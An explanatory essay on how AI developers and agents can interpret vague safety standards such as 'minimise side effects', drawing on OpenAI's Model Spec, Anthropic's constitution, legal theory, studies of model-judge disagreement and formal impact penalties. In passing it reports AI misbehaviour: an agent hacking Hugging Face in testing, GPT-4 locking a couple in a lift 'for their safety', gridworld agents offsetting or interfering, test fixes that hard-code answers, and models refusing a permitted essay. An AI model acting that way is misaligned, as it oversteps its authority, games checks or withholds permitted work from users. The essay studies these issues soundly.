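# Interpreting undefined safety standards for AI systems, such as minimising side effects

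## What the standards say and what they leave undefined

An undefined standard states an aim without specifying how to measure it or what counts as meeting it. For example, AI companies tell their systems to minimise side effects, which are, roughly, changes that a system causes but its task did not require. This standard applies above all to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages or spending money.

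Few people object to minimising side effects, but the word "minimise" does not specify which effects count, how to add them up, or how much effort to put into avoiding them. An agent that books a flight, for example, spends money, passes personal data to an airline and takes a seat that someone else might have wanted. A developer (the organisation that builds an AI system, or an application on top of one) has to decide how to treat such effects before it can show that it meets the standard, and the system has to decide again whenever it acts, often within seconds.

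### The side-effects section of OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 12 September 2025, the company added a section headed "Control and communicate side effects", along with other principles for agents (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). The wording below comes from the 27 October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025), which later editions have replaced.

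OpenAI tells the model to "minimize side effects — especially irreversible ones", and to keep each action proportionate to the objective, all within limits the user and the model have agreed on. It then gives two slightly different guiding principles. Under the first, the model should tailor its actions narrowly and avoid additional external impacts. Under the second, it should avoid bad surprises, which OpenAI describes as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user might not have meant to permit. If an agent sorting a folder also corrects a spelling mistake in one of the files, that is an additional impact but hardly a bad surprise. OpenAI does not say which principle governs when they conflict.

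In place of a definition there is a list of examples:

- direct expenditures, such as buying tickets
- sending emails
- deleting files on the user's computer
- modifying external documents
- tool requests, including ordinary web requests, that contain sensitive data about the user
- expanding permissions to systems or data
- delegating work to a sub-agent, which may cause side effects of its own
- generating tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, since even these may cost the user time and money

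Several of these are often the task itself. A user who asks for a train ticket wants the agent to spend money, so a purchase is not always a side effect. The list also mixes changes in the world (a deleted file) with resource use, which covers what the system consumes or gains access to while working (tokens, permissions). If generating text, the last item, counts as a side effect, then every action has side effects, including asking the user whether to act. "Minimise" therefore cannot mean "reduce to zero", and the reader has to decide how much reduction is enough.

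OpenAI wants the model to prefer reversible actions to irreversible ones, and actions it can undo itself to ones the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, the model should consider backing up the present state, trying a dry run, keeping a record of what it did and how to reverse it, and making its work easy for authorised people to follow and interrupt. When the right balance between side effects, cost, speed and quality is unclear, the model should ask in advance if practical. Otherwise it should make assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible readings of what the user wants.

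In the main worked example, a user asks the model to clean up a mailbox by unsubscribing from newsletters the user does not read and deleting promotional emails from the last six months. In the answer OpenAI marks as compliant, the model points out that both steps could be hard to undo. It offers to list the newsletters the user has not opened in months before unsubscribing from any, and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them, and it asks whether that suits the user. In the answer marked as a violation, the model cheerfully agrees and starts unsubscribing and deleting in bulk, without first showing the user what it will remove.

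### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026 without announcing any change to this section. It made a larger revision on 29 October 2026, after a period of scrutiny in which it had disclosed that one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents a document reorganised around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the changelog records that guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between objectives is clearer, and that controlling side effects is now a user-level principle.

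The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root principles rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System-level instructions from OpenAI come next, followed by instructions from developers (which OpenAI uses to mean only customers who build on its models) and then from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. A user-level principle is a default that applies until someone explicitly overrides it. The side-effects section had been at root level since 2025.

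How much this matters is debatable. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (November 2026), thezvi regretted the demotion but also reported the opinion of Claude Opus, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, that it changes nothing in practice, given what users could already do. That view has some merit, because under the 2025 wording a user could already widen the limits within which the duty applied. But a user could not switch the duty off, and now it seems they can. This change matters most for people outside the conversation, because the 2025 text also called for minimal disruption to "non-users", and a user who waives the default waives it for them too, unless some higher principle protects them.

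A related instruction stayed at root level. As thezvi quotes it, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this instruction, a model could excuse almost any action by assuming it had no real consequences.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic publishes a comparable document for its Claude models, called a constitution. It relies less on rules of action and more on character and judgment than the Model Spec does, and thezvi thinks the Model Spec's 2026 revision has widened this difference.

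In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to behave as a conscientious professional would, staying within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do and responsibly handling the tools and access they entrust to it. During autonomous work, Claude should take special care over potentially destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before such an action. Anthropic recognises that waiting for people slows the work, and suggests that Claude look for ways to avoid the delay, for instance by making its choices clear and reversible while it carries on.

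On drastic action, Anthropic tells Claude not to take high-stakes autonomous steps that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. If Claude disagrees with an instruction, it should raise concerns or decline to take part rather than act on its own. It should also not seek to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways. This applies to money, computation and access credentials to the extent that they confer power. OpenAI is more specific and forbids its models from accumulating such resources as an end in itself.

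Anthropic's standard relies on authorisation, while OpenAI's relies on the amount of side effects. Whether people would prohibit an action if asked is easier to judge than whether it has the least possible side effects, at least when the stakes are high and the answer is obvious. For small changes that nobody thought to mention, the difficulty mostly remains, because the AI has to guess what people would have said.

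### Where the concern came from

The field got the term "side effects" largely from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. The paper describes a robot whose designers reward it for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot may knock it over, since the reward depends only on the box. The designers did not want the vase broken, but they forgot to mention it, and they could never list everything the robot should avoid damaging.

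Amodei and colleagues hoped for a general method, such as a mathematical penalty on an agent's impact, that would work without a list of everything the agent should avoid damaging. They also saw a problem with such a penalty: a robot that loses points for any change in the room has a reason to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it. Nine years later OpenAI stated the same aim in ordinary English, for models that can read it. The developer no longer has to write a formula, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a side effect and how much each one matters.

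### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit or a $100 spending cap, fixes its content in advance. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care" or "spend no more than necessary", leaves whoever applies it to decide part of what it requires. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so rules tend to be worth writing when the same situation recurs often. AI agents delete files and send emails many times a day, so Kaplow's reasoning favours writing rules for the most common actions and leaving the rest to the standard.

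Specific rules and general standards both have flaws. A $100 cap lets an agent waste $99 but stops it from spending $101 when the task plainly needs it. In the mailbox example, a rule against deleting anything without confirmation would delay removing obvious junk and would not prevent hasty unsubscribing. "Minimise side effects" covers both cases, but two sensible readers may apply it differently.

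OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) makes a similar distinction between hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, and defaults, which they can. It also describes "decision rubrics", which are lists of considerations for grey areas rather than mechanical rules. Its example is the side-effects section, whose considerations the model should balance against finishing the task quickly and well. At the time, that section sat at root level, which OpenAI reserved for explicit boundaries. This was odd because nobody could override the duty, yet it had no fixed content. Moving the section to user level resolved this, whether or not that was the reason for the move.

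OpenAI argues that ambiguity becomes more harmful as models grow more capable and act more independently, and that specific guidance reduces variation in how models handle similar requests. These are reasons to write more rules, but OpenAI also doubts that explicit rules can capture everything that matters. Its remedy is to use worked examples, which are meant to work somewhat like decided cases in law. How much this helps depends on the examples. thezvi complains that many of the new ones in the 2026 revision have obvious answers, and so teach little about difficult cases. The older email example has the same weakness. It shows that asking first is clearly better than deleting in bulk without a word, but not whether the model may move the promotional emails to a bin that empties after thirty days and tell the user it has done so.

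### A standard for the developer and a standard for the system

The same sentence can require different things when it binds an organisation than when it instructs a machine. The Model Spec does some of both. OpenAI described most of the 2025 text as direct instructions to the model, but said in a March 2026 post that its primary audience is human: employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers. Legislation usually binds the organisation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as technically feasible.

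A developer can study thousands of runs, compare designs and write down its reasons over months. It can also change the agent's environment. For example, the developer of an email agent can remove the tool for permanent deletion and leave only archiving, which prevents a class of irreversible side effects without relying on the model's judgment. The agent has only the tools it was given and the mailbox it is working in. As OpenAI notes, a model rarely knows the user's full situation, what the user will do with the result, or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

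One bad deletion therefore does not prove that the developer fell short, even though a good average would not excuse it. OpenAI writes the Model Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of its models' present behaviour. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company repeated with the October revision that current models do not yet fully reflect the text. A critic who wants to hold OpenAI to the standard thus has to say whether the fault lies in the model's conduct or in the company's efforts to improve it.

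### Five open questions

Wording like this leaves both the developer and the system with five open questions: what to compare side effects against, how to measure them, which affected people to count, how far to reduce the effects, and how much task performance to give up to do so. All five arise in the mailbox example.

Identifying side effects requires a baseline, the state with which the result is compared, and OpenAI does not name one. If the baseline is the mailbox before the clean-up, every archived message counts as a difference, but so does a newsletter that arrived in the meantime and had nothing to do with the agent. The baseline could instead be the mailbox as it would be if the agent had done nothing, or as the user would have left it after an hour of tidying by hand. Under the last of these, deleting a boarding pass would be a side effect, but deleting two thousand adverts would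 not.

The standards also don't define how to measure side effects. Counting affected messages makes forty wrongly archived adverts look worse than one permanently deleted receipt, though most users would consider the deleted receipt worse. OpenAI says that irreversible effects are worse, but doesn't say how much worse.

The standards only partly settle whose interests count. The 2025 text includes non-users but doesn't specify how much their inconvenience matters. Unsubscribing from a newsletter means a small publisher loses a reader, which the user presumably accepts. But if two people share the mailbox, one may never open a newsletter that the other reads every week.

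It is harder to decide how many precautions to take. Showing the user a list before unsubscribing lowers the risk of a mistake. Asking about each newsletter separately, making a full backup or doing a trial run on ten messages would each lower it a little more. But each precaution takes time, which OpenAI also counts as a side effect, and the company warns elsewhere in the 2025 edition that people who must confirm trivial actions may learn to confirm everything. Taken literally, "minimise" sets no limit on precautions short of leaving the mailbox alone.

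A cautious action can also leave the task unfinished. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for deletion and the model proposes archiving. That suits someone who wants a tidier inbox, but it may free no space for someone whose storage is full. Sometimes there is a firm rule for such conflicts. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the 2026 revision in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, because honesty takes priority over the task. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. There is no such rule for whether to archive or delete an old advert, so the agent has to weigh the risk of a mistake against the job the user gave it.

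## How to read a standard that defines no measure

A developer that has to minimise side effects can read the duty in at least five ways. It can aim for the lowest level of side effects that anyone could achieve, or ask what harm the author of the standard wanted to prevent. It can pick something it can count and treat that as the standard. It can do what comparable companies do. Or it can conclude that the words are too vague to require anything.

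Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, a small program that checks whether other software works. The agent might edit four files, install a software library and delete a folder of old results that is in the way. Whether it has minimised side effects depends on how one interprets that standard.

### The literal reading

To minimise something is to make it as small as possible. An author who wanted less than that could have written "limit" or "reduce". A literal reading also leaves developers few excuses, because they can't defend a careless deletion as reasonable when there was a cleaner way to do the task.

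An agent causes the fewest side effects by doing nothing, so even someone who reads "minimise side effects" literally should compare only the ways of finishing the task. Even then, the option with the fewest side effects can be a bad one. For example, the smallest edit that makes a test pass is often a single line that returns the expected answer and leaves the fault in place. A proper repair is better, though it changes more code. Comparing side effects also requires a way to measure them, and researchers have proposed several formulas without agreeing on one.

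The wording also counts against the literal reading. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the sentence about minimising side effects includes an instruction to keep each action proportionate to the objective. If the model always had to cause the least possible disturbance, that instruction would be redundant.

### The purposive reading

A purposive reader interprets the words in light of the problem the author wanted to solve. For the coding agent, the purpose is presumably to keep the user and their colleagues from losing work or being unpleasantly surprised. On this reading, the four-file repair is fine, but deleting the old results may not be if someone still needs them.

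OpenAI favours this approach. In 2025 it told the model to consider the intent behind instructions as well as their wording, and to read the Model Spec in the same way. CNA reports that the October 2026 revision makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the whole document. According to Clubic, OpenAI's reason is that models which apply instructions word for word fail in situations nobody foresaw.

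A standard can be difficult to interpret because it can have several purposes. If an agent copies a database to a faster server, its user may be pleased but the customers whose data was copied may be alarmed, so whether the agent met the standard depends on whom the reader thinks the standard protects. A broad purpose can also seem to justify drastic action. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange in which GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. When a couple asked for the lobby during a deadly epidemic, GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. It kept them there through sixteen simulated hours of shouting and crying, and released them later.

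OpenAI tries to prevent this kind of overreach by letting a model use purpose to decide how to act within its permissions, but not to expand them. The model may use OpenAI's goal of benefiting humanity to interpret a principle, but it may not pursue that goal unless someone instructs it to. It should also show when it is guessing. In an example from the 2026 revision, reported by Infobae, a model comparing job offers may rely on the user's earlier wish for predictable hours, as long as it makes that assumption visible and lets the user correct it.

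### Treating a proxy as the standard

The developer could instead count the files its agent changes outside the folder the user named, and treat a lower count as better compliance. Anyone can check this number, and engineers can use it to compare versions of the agent without arguing over every case. Agents work at a scale that makes some kind of counting unavoidable.

However, the file count matters only as far as it tracks harm, and it tends to track harm less closely once the developer trains the agent to lower it. The agent could put all its changes into one unmanageable file, or leave a serious fault unfixed because it is in another folder. The count is useful evidence about side effects, but a developer that treats it as the standard is no longer checking whether anyone was harmed.

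### Following industry practice

Other companies' practices show what can reasonably be achieved and affect what users expect. If every coding agent installs missing libraries without asking, few users will be surprised when one does.

A whole industry can be careless, particularly when customers pay for speed. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that industry custom could not settle what care required, since an entire trade may be slow to adopt available equipment.

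### Treating the words as too vague to bind

American courts can strike down a law that is too unclear to guide behaviour or to prevent arbitrary enforcement, as the Supreme Court did in 1971 with a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies. He et al. suggest that AI developers could use a similar doctrine against excessively vague principles, such as an instruction to choose the "most worthwhile" response. The argument has some force for side effects, because if nobody can tell whether a developer has minimised them, critics can accuse whichever developer they dislike.

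Still, courts use the doctrine largely to protect people from punishment under criminal laws that gave them inadequate guidance. A developer has weaker grounds to complain about a standard it published itself. A phrase can also be unclear in borderline cases but clear in others. A coding agent that wipes an unrelated hard drive has failed to minimise side effects under any of the other readings. The agent also has to decide what to do with the folder of old results, whether or not anyone has defined the term.

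The purposive reading is the best starting point, mainly because it covers cases nobody listed and because OpenAI asks for it. The other readings can still help. A file count is evidence, common practice is a rough minimum, and the literal meaning is a way to choose between two methods that do the job equally well. Two purposive readers may still disagree about the folder, so the developer has to choose which questions to settle beforehand.

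### When to settle the content in advance

Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content, not by how complex they are, so a rule about deleting folders can include twenty pages of exceptions.

The extra work of writing a rule is wasted if the situation it covers never arises, but everyone who acts under a standard has to do extra work to apply it, and whoever judges them later has to do that work again. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to do what a law requires if they can easily find out what that is, which favours rules.

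A rule is worth writing when n × s is greater than F, where F is the extra cost of writing the rule, s is the extra cost of applying the standard once, and n is the number of times the same question comes up. Suppose a developer would have to spend $20,000 on studying when its agent may delete folders, and leaving the question open costs ten cents each time in computation, interruptions and mistakes. The rule pays for itself after the question has come up 200,000 times.

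Here n is the number of times the same question recurs, not the number of tasks, so the fact that an agent performs millions of tasks does not by itself favour rules. Ten million tasks might include a million deletions of folders that the software can rebuild and a single request to close a dead relative's online accounts. The developer should write a rule for the folders and leave the accounts to the standard. Many cases fall in between, because the action is common but the reasons for it vary. For example, a simple rule about deletion would treat a folder the software can rebuild the same as one that holds the only copy of a year's results.

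AI makes complicated rules more practical, because software can follow a rulebook too long for employees to read in full. It also makes standards easier to use, because a model can apply one in seconds. But models can make mistakes when they apply standards, and the case for a rule is stronger where those mistakes are frequent or irreversible.

A bigger difference from law is that nobody reviews most of what an agent does, so the model's interpretation at the time stands. In law, a court eventually decides what a standard required. He et al. argue that the value of an open-ended standard depends on the institutions that guard against misinterpretation, and that AI training lacks comparable ones.

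With agents, one compromise is to write a rule for a single task, which is hard to imagine in legislation. In OpenAI's example of a business trip to London, the agent proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for the bookings before it starts. The agent drafts the rule and the user only has to confirm it, so F is tiny. According to Clubic, the 2026 revision forbids the agent from exceeding those limits, even for the user's benefit. But a number rarely covers everything. In another of the revision's examples, the user lets ChatGPT pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking, but it must still stop if it has reason to doubt the bank details.

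### How far readers disagree

He et al. measured how often AI models disagree about whether a response complies with a written principle. They were concerned about constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises and compares answers using such principles, and developers then train on its judgments. Arbitrary variation in those judgments makes the training vary arbitrarily too.

The researchers took 56 principles from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution and reworded them as requirements on a response. Five open-source models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then answered yes or no to whether each response in a sample from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, complied. They tested all 56 principles on 1,000 conversations and used 5,000 for the five principles that caused the most disagreement.

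They measured disagreement using entropy. If a share p of the judges answer yes, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Entropy is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. With five judges, a four-to-one vote gives about 0.72 and a three-to-two vote about 0.97.

For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations. One of the five most contested principles was to "minimize assumptions about the user" that the dialogue does not explicitly support. Its average entropy was 0.59.

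The researchers then told every judge to interpret the principle in a particular way. They wrote twelve such instructions, based on theories and maxims of legal interpretation. Under the narrow one, judges kept to the ordinary meaning of the words, and under the broad one they looked to the purpose. Average entropy changed as follows:

| Principle (shortened) | No instruction | Narrow | Broad | Lowest of the twelve |
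|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Telling the judges how to read a standard usually reduced their disagreement, but no single instruction worked best for every standard, and the broad one slightly increased disagreement about human control. Some instructions also caused disputes in conversations where the judges had previously agreed. After subtracting these new disputes from the number resolved, only one of the twelve instructions reduced disagreement about the principle concerning humanity's benefit. A developer that adopts the purposive reading should therefore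 check that it makes judgments more consistent for the standard in question.

Rewriting the principles had a larger effect. A single model judged each response twelve times, once under each instruction, and a smaller model revised the five principles that produced the most disagreement. "Minimize overall threats to humanity" became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", and average entropy on the 5,000 conversations fell from 0.413 to 0.033. Every annotator who rated this revision thought it mostly preserved the meaning. But a developer can prioritise reducing risks and harm without getting close to the minimum, so the new version is arguably less demanding.

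The evidence that the word "minimise" causes disagreement is mixed. It appears in 11 of the 56 principles. When one model applied the twelve instructions, 8 of those 11 were among the 20 principles with the most disagreement, about twice as many as chance would produce. But among the five different models, only 4 of the 19 most contested principles that He and colleagues list contain the word, about as many as chance would produce. Many of the principles that contain "minimise" also concern vast subjects, such as threats to humanity, which may be the actual cause of the disagreement.

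Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for situations in which models behave differently. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

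Some of that divergence reflects companies' different goals. It is still awkward for a developer that hopes to follow industry practice, because in these cases there was no common practice.

OpenAI's models are a better test of the wording because they share a Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked answers from five OpenAI models against the full Model Spec. By majority vote, they found fault with all five answers in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of those where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues attribute many of these failures to contradictions and ambiguities in the document. That is plausible, but hard questions might cause both disagreement and failure even if the document were well written. All five answers passed in 76.1% of the random scenarios, so the document was not too vague to apply.

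The three evaluators also disagreed with one another. Across 5,000 answers, each pair reached the same verdict between 67% and 77% of the time. They flagged about 40% of answers on average, and evaluators flagging answers at random at that rate would agree roughly 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

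In one dispute, a parent had asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it on the grounds that leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. Both evaluators had read the same document, and neither was careless. They disagreed about whether an omission can be inaccurate, which is much like the question of whether a harmless change counts as a side effect.

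Both studies used conversations, not agents with tools, so neither shows how often readers would disagree about a deleted folder.

### Agreement and correctness

If a developer revises its standard until readers agree, the readers may still all be wrong. One of the revision methods that He and colleagues tried turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement that every response include at least one "safety-promoting song or rhyme". Anyone can check whether a response meets that requirement, but meeting it has little to do with long-term risks for humanity.

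Entropy cannot detect this kind of failure because it is zero whenever all the judges give the same verdict, right or wrong. Models that learned from similar data may also share the same blind spots. Zhang and colleagues found that all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and considered this a breach of OpenAI's instruction to present any point of view on request. The models' agreement does not help to decide whether the refusal or the instruction was wrong.

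Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it sets a minimum error rate. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 gave different verdicts on about 32% of the answers. If each answer has one correct verdict, one of the two models was wrong every time they differed, so their average error rate was at least about 16%. If they had agreed on every answer, their error rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

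To test correctness, the developer needs something outside the panel of readers, such as the author's intentions or the experience of people the agent affected. In March 2026 OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios for measuring how well its models follow the Model Spec. OpenAI also uses the scenarios to check whether models interpret the text as intended. This does test fidelity to the author, but it doesn't show whether the author gave enough thought to the user's colleagues.

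Consistency is still worth having. Users can predict a consistent agent, and once somebody notices a consistent mistake, the developer can correct it everywhere.

### How examples narrow a standard

Courts make standards more definite by deciding cases and following their earlier decisions. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, discusses precedent in connection with how legal commands evolve, and his distinction between rules and standards explains why precedent is appealing. The first court has to work out what the standard requires, and later courts can reuse its answer, so the standard gradually becomes more like a rule.

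A developer could do the same for its coding agent. It might decide that the agent may delete a temporary folder the agent created, and later that the agent may not delete an old folder merely because its name looks temporary. In a third case, the agent might want to delete a folder that it did not create but that the software can rebuild in a minute. If the developer allows this and explains why, the next reader knows that being able to restore a folder matters more than who made it. Without the explanation, the three decisions would fit many different principles.

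OpenAI prefers the worked examples in the Model Spec to be a small number of cases close to an important decision boundary. Legal precedent gets much of its force from the fact that a court that abandons one normally has to say so and defend the change. The Model Spec's examples lack this feature. Under the 2025 text, models must follow only the version they were trained on and ignore earlier and later ones, so if OpenAI removes an example, models trained on the new version can disregard it.

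### The objection that the developer writes its own law

Unlike a legislature, which does not decide cases under the standards it writes, an AI developer can write the standard, choose the examples, train the model on them and grade the results. It can then interpret "minimise" to mean whatever its product already does. At OpenAI, staff from many departments approve the final text of the Model Spec. They may disagree, but they all work for the company whose conduct the text is supposed to govern. He et al. similarly complain that the field lacks the elections, judicial review and public records that hold lawmakers to account.

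OpenAI answers that it publishes the text, invites criticism and has changed it in response to public feedback. Publication also forces the company to make changes openly. This is a fair answer when the standard is voluntary. Most companies write their own codes of conduct, and a public one is better than a private one.

Letting the public write the principles would not remove the problem, because someone would still have to interpret even a sensible list. When Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 American adults to help write a constitution, they submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. He et al. point out that one proposal was that an AI "must protect its existence at all costs", and that some pairs of proposals contradicted each other.

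The objection is stronger when the standard comes from a law or a contract, or when the side effects fall on people who never chose the product. A developer can partly answer it by recording its interpretation, with dated examples and reasons, before testing the agent. If the developer sees the results first and then decides that old folders do not count, an outsider has good reason to suspect that it chose the interpretation to fit the results.

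## Formal measures of side effects and why none is agreed

A developer that wants to commit to an interpretation before testing could write it as a formula. Researchers proposed several formulas for side effects between 2018 and 2020, mostly for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. They were trying to supply the general penalty that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had suggested.

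The proposals share a structure, but researchers disagree about how to specify its parts. A choice that prevents one kind of bad behaviour often permits another.

### Task reward minus a penalty

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out the common form. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

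The deviation measure d quantifies how far the current state is from the baseline, and the weight β converts that number into units of reward.

Suppose a robot loses 5 points in total for breaking an object. It will go round a vase if walking through it would save only 2 points' worth of time, but it will still break eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a ban because a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette however much the user wanted it.

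However, the formula does not distinguish the changes the task required from other changes. The eggs and the vase differ only in how much reward the robot gains by breaking them, so if speed were worth 6 points, the robot would walk through the vase.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. It requires no prediction, and it works well if only the agent changes anything. To show what happens when other things change too, Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld, a board of squares on which an agent moves. It represents a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's moves, and a customer eats it if it reaches the end. The agent's task is to walk to a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish.

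Nobody can put an eaten dish back on the belt, so when the baseline is the starting state, the customer's meal counts as a departure from it. This gives the agent a reason to take the dish away before the customer eats it, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. A coding agent with the same baseline would have a reason to stop a colleague from updating a shared file.

The inaction baseline, which is the world as it would have been if the agent had done nothing from the start, avoids this problem because the customer eats the sushi in that world too. But many tasks exist to change what would otherwise have happened. In another gridworld, a vase travels along the belt and breaks at the end, and the agent earns its reward by lifting the vase off. After that, the real vase is intact while the baseline vase breaks, so the agent keeps losing points for the difference. The agent therefore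 scores best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. Undoing the benefit of the task in this way is called offsetting.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed restarting the comparison at every step. Their stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent loses points for lifting the vase only once, when it earns the reward. After that, the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

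A comparison over a single step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the agent is never penalised for it. One remedy is to compare simulated futures instead of present states. One future begins with the agent's action and the other with the agent doing nothing, and in both the agent stays inactive from then on.

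Even this can fail, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows with an agent that has to go to a shop and opens the front door to leave. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The agent is penalised for the vase as soon as it opens the door, because in the simulation it does nothing more and the door stays open. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a house whose door never opened, so the agent has a reason to close it.

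Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, since it undoes an effect of the agent's earlier action. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, distinguish the two cases by their relation to the task. Closing the door is good because opening it was a means to reach the shop, but putting the vase back on the belt is bad because saving it was the purpose of the task. The inaction baseline encourages both kinds of offsetting, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline and suggest deriving it from a causal map of what follows from completing the task, though they admit that this is harder for tasks without a definite end point.

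### Relative reachability

The designer must also choose how to measure distance from the baseline. An obvious measure is how hard it would be to return to it. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x, which is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot. The unreachability measure is 1 − R(current; baseline).

This measure reaches its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible action, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. If a task requires an irreversible action, such as breaking an egg, the agent therefore gets no additional penalty for further irreversible damage, such as setting fire to the kitchen.

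Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 alternative, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here S is the set of possible states, |S| is the number of them, and the sum runs over every state s. Taking the maximum with 0 means that only losses count.

For example, a robot might be able to stand in any of five places in a room with one vase, which is either intact or broken, so there are ten possible states. From the baseline, where the vase is intact, the robot can reach all ten. Once it breaks the vase, it can reach only the five in which the vase is broken. Each lost state contributes 1 − 0 = 1 to the sum, and each remaining state contributes 1 − 1 = 0. The penalty is 5/10, or 0.5, before multiplying by β.

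The result depends heavily on how the designer describes the room. If the designer distinguishes intact, chipped and broken vases, there are fifteen states. Breaking the vase removes ten of them, so the penalty for the same accident is 0.67.

The penalty also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of vases broken. If each vase is either intact or broken, every breakage halves the number of states the robot can still reach, so the penalty for breaking k vases is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. That is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.875 for three. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases is larger than for breaking one, which is an improvement on unreachability, but it is less than twice as large.

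This example leaves out the time it takes to reach a state. In the discounted version, reachability falls with every step needed. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The agent therefore loses a few points for reversible changes that take time to undo. A coding agent that deletes a folder it can restore from a backup loses no points in the undiscounted version and a few in the discounted one.

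Both versions give every state equal importance, although people care more about some than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps using human feedback.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure changes in what the agent could achieve. The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random and which it does not actually pursue. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the total future reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

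Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|

where "no-op" means doing nothing for one step. Turner and colleagues then divide by a scaling term, such as the sum of the no-op values, because the units of reward are arbitrary.

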